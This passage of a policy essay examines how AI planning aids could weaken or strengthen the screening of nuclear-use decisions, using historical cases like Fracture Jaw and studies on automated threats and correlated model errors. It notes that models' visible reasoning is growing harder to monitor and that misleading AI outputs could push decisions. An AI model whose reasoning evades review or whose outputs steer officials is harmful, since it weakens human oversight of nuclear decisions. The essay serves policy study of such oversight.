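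Searching for a favorable opinion is harder with a human staff than with an AI adviser. An officer can ask several colleagues, but they remember being asked, and some will object or tell someone else.

### Predicted allies and real ones

Eisenhower's conditions for entering the war in Indochina let London block any nuclear use there by declining to join. An AI aid could bring conditions like these into planning much earlier. For each plan, it could list the foreign bases the aircraft need, the governments that could close them and what those governments have said in the past. With such an aid, officers planning for Vietnam in 1968 would have seen the CIA's warning about Japanese bases even if they hadn't looked for it.

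A forecast of an ally's reaction is a poor substitute for asking the ally, though. In May 1953 Walter Bedell Smith predicted that a quick success against China would win back most of the allies it had alienated. A model that started from the same hopeful assumptions might have made the same prediction and assigned it a probability. Staff who are satisfied with such a forecast have less reason to consult the allied government, and can keep a plan secret from it for longer. Simulating the ally's reaction also can't replace the ally's power to refuse bombers the use of its airfields.

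Congress would have a similar problem. In 1954 its leaders learned by questioning Admiral Radford in person that the service chiefs disagreed with him. An administration that brought them an AI assessment could choose which version to show. To question that assessment as they questioned Radford, legislators would need access to the model, or at least to a full record of its answers.

### Faster answers in a slow crisis

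AI could give leaders more time or less. Messmer thinks faster analysis in early warning systems could give them longer to decide and to calm a crisis. But people may also have too little time or information to challenge a wrong answer from an AI system. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that existing systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information.

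The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to say which effect would be larger. The Joint Staff first estimated that a strike on the missile sites alone would take 52 sorties, and Kennedy didn't hear until several days later that it would take 250. A planning aid that included air defenses from the start might have ended his interest in a small, clean strike on the first day. But it could also have given him a complete and convincing strike plan that day, while he still favored a strike and before his advisers had split into teams and criticized each other's work. The aid would have helped if it had sped up the criticism as much as the planning.

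How an aid presents its output can also affect the pace of a discussion. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where former military advisers, behavioral scientists, technology developers and others played through a simulated nuclear crisis with an AI tool. Several groups thought that, in a real crisis, warnings and graphs on a screen could determine what people discussed and when. The organizers did not measure this effect.

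### The president's own decision

No AI aid in the Pentagon's current plans would take away the president's authority, and one could help protect it. Software that compared plans with the president's orders could flag an assumption like General Twining's in 1953, when he promised Curtis LeMay an authorization that only the president could give. It could also have compared the emergency orders of 1964 with policy at the time and found the faults that officials did not correct until 1968. Few people could read those orders because they were secret, so a program that could check them without adding another reader would have had an advantage over a larger staff.

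The president would still depend on how others described the situation. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, ask whether American policy would allow a person to carry an algorithm's recommendation for a nuclear attack to the president, or whether someone must first understand the data and form an independent judgment. The policy's promise of a human "in the loop" does not settle this. They also show how much the wording of an output matters. If a system detects an enemy fueling a missile and reports "fueling," an analyst will probably look for more information, but a report of "preparing to launch" gives the analyst a conclusion that may be wrong.

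An aid could also give a leader the support that advisers withheld. In 1990 Dick Cheney had to ask General Powell for a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, so the person with the strongest doubts controlled the answer. With a capable model, Cheney could have bypassed Powell. The model might have produced the same estimate as Powell's study, that destroying one division would take many weapons. But Cheney could then have asked for a target that needed fewer, and no one with Powell's military experience would have been in the conversation to object.

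The workshop participants similarly noticed that they tended to accept the AI's output when it matched their expectations. One remarked, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." They more often set the output aside when it contradicted them. If leaders behave the same way, an aid that is right half the time will mostly strengthen whatever they already wanted to do, rather than have a neutral effect.

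### Fewer people to leak

Leaks and outside questions have also screened nuclear plans. AI tools usually create records, which could make a hidden plan easier to find. An inspector could search the prompts from every command for nuclear targets, which nobody could have done with conversations and handwritten notes in 1968.

But AI also reduces the number of people who have to know about a plan. The army's atomic study for Dien Bien Phu went to the intelligence and psychological warfare sections, whose objections helped to defeat the proposal. A small planning group with a good model could estimate fallout, aircraft losses and foreign reactions without consulting other sections. Fewer people would then be able to raise objections or pass news of the plan to the president or the press.

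### Fracture Jaw with an AI planning aid

In early 1968, officers in the Pacific prepared Fracture Jaw, a plan for nuclear strikes in Vietnam. It is a useful test case because the president learned about it late and largely by accident. Suppose both the planners and the White House had used modern AI aids.

If an AI aid at the White House had been able to read Admiral Sharp's cable to General Wheeler, it might have found the plan on 1 February. Walt Rostow could then have mentioned the planning in his memorandum to Johnson the next day. Johnson spoke to Wheeler that evening and could have told him to stop the work, ten days before Sharp stopped it.

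The officers would probably have prevented this. They wanted strict secrecy, and military computer systems can restrict a file to a handful of people. An aid can summarize only files it has permission to read. The White House would have needed a standing rule giving its own system access to all nuclear planning, including plans the Joint Chiefs had not yet asked to see.

An aid in Okinawa could have changed the plan. If Sharp's group had asked it for objections, it might have produced the CIA's forecast of a furious reaction in Japan and the JASON scientists' calculation that American bases were more vulnerable to nuclear weapons than the enemy's forces. Wheeler had asked for the arguments on both sides. But if the group had asked only for targets, warheads and aircraft, the aid would have provided only those, unless someone had set it up to add objections automatically.

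An AI aid would also have sped up the planning. When Westmoreland approved the plan on 10 February, other staffs had not yet written the supporting plans that Sharp wanted. With an aid, the Okinawa group might have finished the main plan and the supporting ones in a couple of days. The plans would then have been ready before the anonymous call to Senate staff on about 5 February.

That call would still have come with a smaller planning staff, since the caller apparently knew nothing about Okinawa. But the questions that followed would have reached Johnson after the plan was complete instead of while officers were still approving it.

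An AI aid would also have made the canceled plan easier to revive. After Sharp ended the project, restarting it would have required bringing the planners back together. With the aid, an officer who had kept the prompts could have recreated most of the plan in an afternoon.

Even with AI aids, no one could have used a nuclear weapon without Johnson's approval. But if Khe Sanh had been collapsing, Westmoreland's request would have come with a more polished plan, including estimates of casualties and of the Chinese reaction, and Johnson would have found it harder to see which objections the plan left out.

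### Does screening weaken threats?

Governments may want less screening so that adversaries take their nuclear threats more seriously. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether a threat is more credible when a computer would carry it out. It asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other, an automated system launches as soon as it detects NATO's response.

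In a survey of 800 members of the public, respondents put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack about 12 percentage points higher when the system was automated. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. A second public survey, with milder wording, also found that automation made the threat more credible, but it found no statistically significant effect on people's willingness to back down.

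The results differed for 117 members of Parliament, who were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat but did not think it more credible. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify.

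In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe automated launch as a temptation for states that want to coerce others. They do not advise any country to adopt it, because doing so could make nuclear war more likely. But their finding implies that screening may weaken a nuclear threat. If people fear a threat more when no human can stop it, they may fear it less when several humans can, as when a president must persuade a skeptical defense secretary and a nervous ally.

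The kinds of screening in the historical cases probably weaken threats only a little, because an adversary cannot be reassured by doubts it never hears about. The Joint Chiefs, for example, kept their hesitation over Korea secret for years. A law requiring Congress to approve a nuclear first strike would be much more visible, so it might weaken threats more. The experiment cannot show how much, because it compared one human with one machine and did not vary the number of advisers. It also gives no reason to use AI for advice, since a person advised by AI still makes the decision and can back down.

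The pressure to automate may grow even if automated threats do not work very well. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that the fear of being left behind may push a state to put more AI and automation into its nuclear forces.

### Separate models for separate advisers

The United States tries to confirm a possible missile attack with two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground-based radar. Depp and Scharre ask whether any use of AI in nuclear operations should likewise require two independent systems, trained on different data and using different algorithms. The same safeguard could apply to advice, with the State Department and the Joint Chiefs using models from different companies.

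Models from different companies may not be different enough to catch each other's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company were more alike, but the more accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A government that bought the two best models might get two that make many of the same mistakes.

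Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

These tests used exam questions and job applications, so they do not show how often models would share a mistake about China or Iran. Jo (2026) also argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree too much depends on how often the researcher expects independent models to agree, and on which models and questions the researcher chooses. Comparing models with random guessing sets a low standard, since tempting wrong answers attract people as well as models. Even so, separate models are better than one, especially if a government chooses models that make different mistakes.

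Keeping one reviewer away from AI altogether might help more. In the invented example with three reviewers, suppose the shared model misleads only two of them, and the third works independently from the original evidence. All three would then miss a bad recommendation in

(0.10 × 0.2) + (0.90 × 0.008) = 0.0272, or about 2.7 percent of cases,

compared with 10.7 percent when all three use the model. The benefit disappears if the third reviewer reads summaries that somebody else wrote with it.

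### Records, dissent and limits on drafting

Recording every prompt and output would make it harder for staff to ask a model repeatedly and report only one answer. A rule could also require any paper that cites a model to state how many times the staff ran it and how the answers divided. A president would learn more from "The model recommended a strike in one run out of five" than from "The model recommended a strike". The records would help only if somebody outside the planning group read them. In Fracture Jaw, the written evidence existed in cables from the first day, but nobody sent them to the president.

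Records also cannot fully show why a model gave an answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for review (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

A government could require a written case against nuclear use to accompany every case for it. Producing one would take little work with an AI aid, and it would help most when an important adviser is abroad, as John Foster Dulles was when the National Security Council accepted the Korean plan in May 1953. But officials soon learn to skim a document that appears every time, whatever its merits. A signed objection from a named official would be harder to ignore, and the official could answer questions about it. The AI aid could help that official prepare without replacing them.

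Pogrebna and Paul's workshop tried a milder version. Participants played the same crisis three times: first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes, false information and cyberattacks, and finally with AI warnings added about points where bias might affect a decision. The warnings did not recommend a course of action, which is sensible because it makes them harder to use as support for one. The workshop does not show that the warnings work, though. The report gives no measured results, and every group played the rounds in the same order, so the players had more practice by the third round.

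FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. This would fill a gap, because most experiments on AI advice have used rested volunteers with nothing at stake. The FAS memo also proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency to the Nuclear Weapons Council. They would bring useful expertise, but their membership would do little to screen a memorandum that somebody writes overnight in a crisis.

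A government could intervene earlier by forbidding staff to use AI to draft new nuclear options unless a named civilian and a senior officer had both approved the work. The drawback is that a president facing a limited attack may quickly want a smaller option than the existing plans offer. The rule would also prevent one of the uses Peters favors, in which a commander whom the president has ordered to retaliate asks a model which strike is most likely to end the war.

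A requirement to notify the White House would be less restrictive than a ban. Military staff could still draft nuclear plans, but they would have to tell the president's staff within a day. Under that rule, Johnson would have heard about the planning before Westmoreland approved anything. The rule would be hard to enforce on general-purpose models that most Pentagon employees can use, because an officer could ask for a conventional plan against the same airfields and swap in nuclear weapons by hand.
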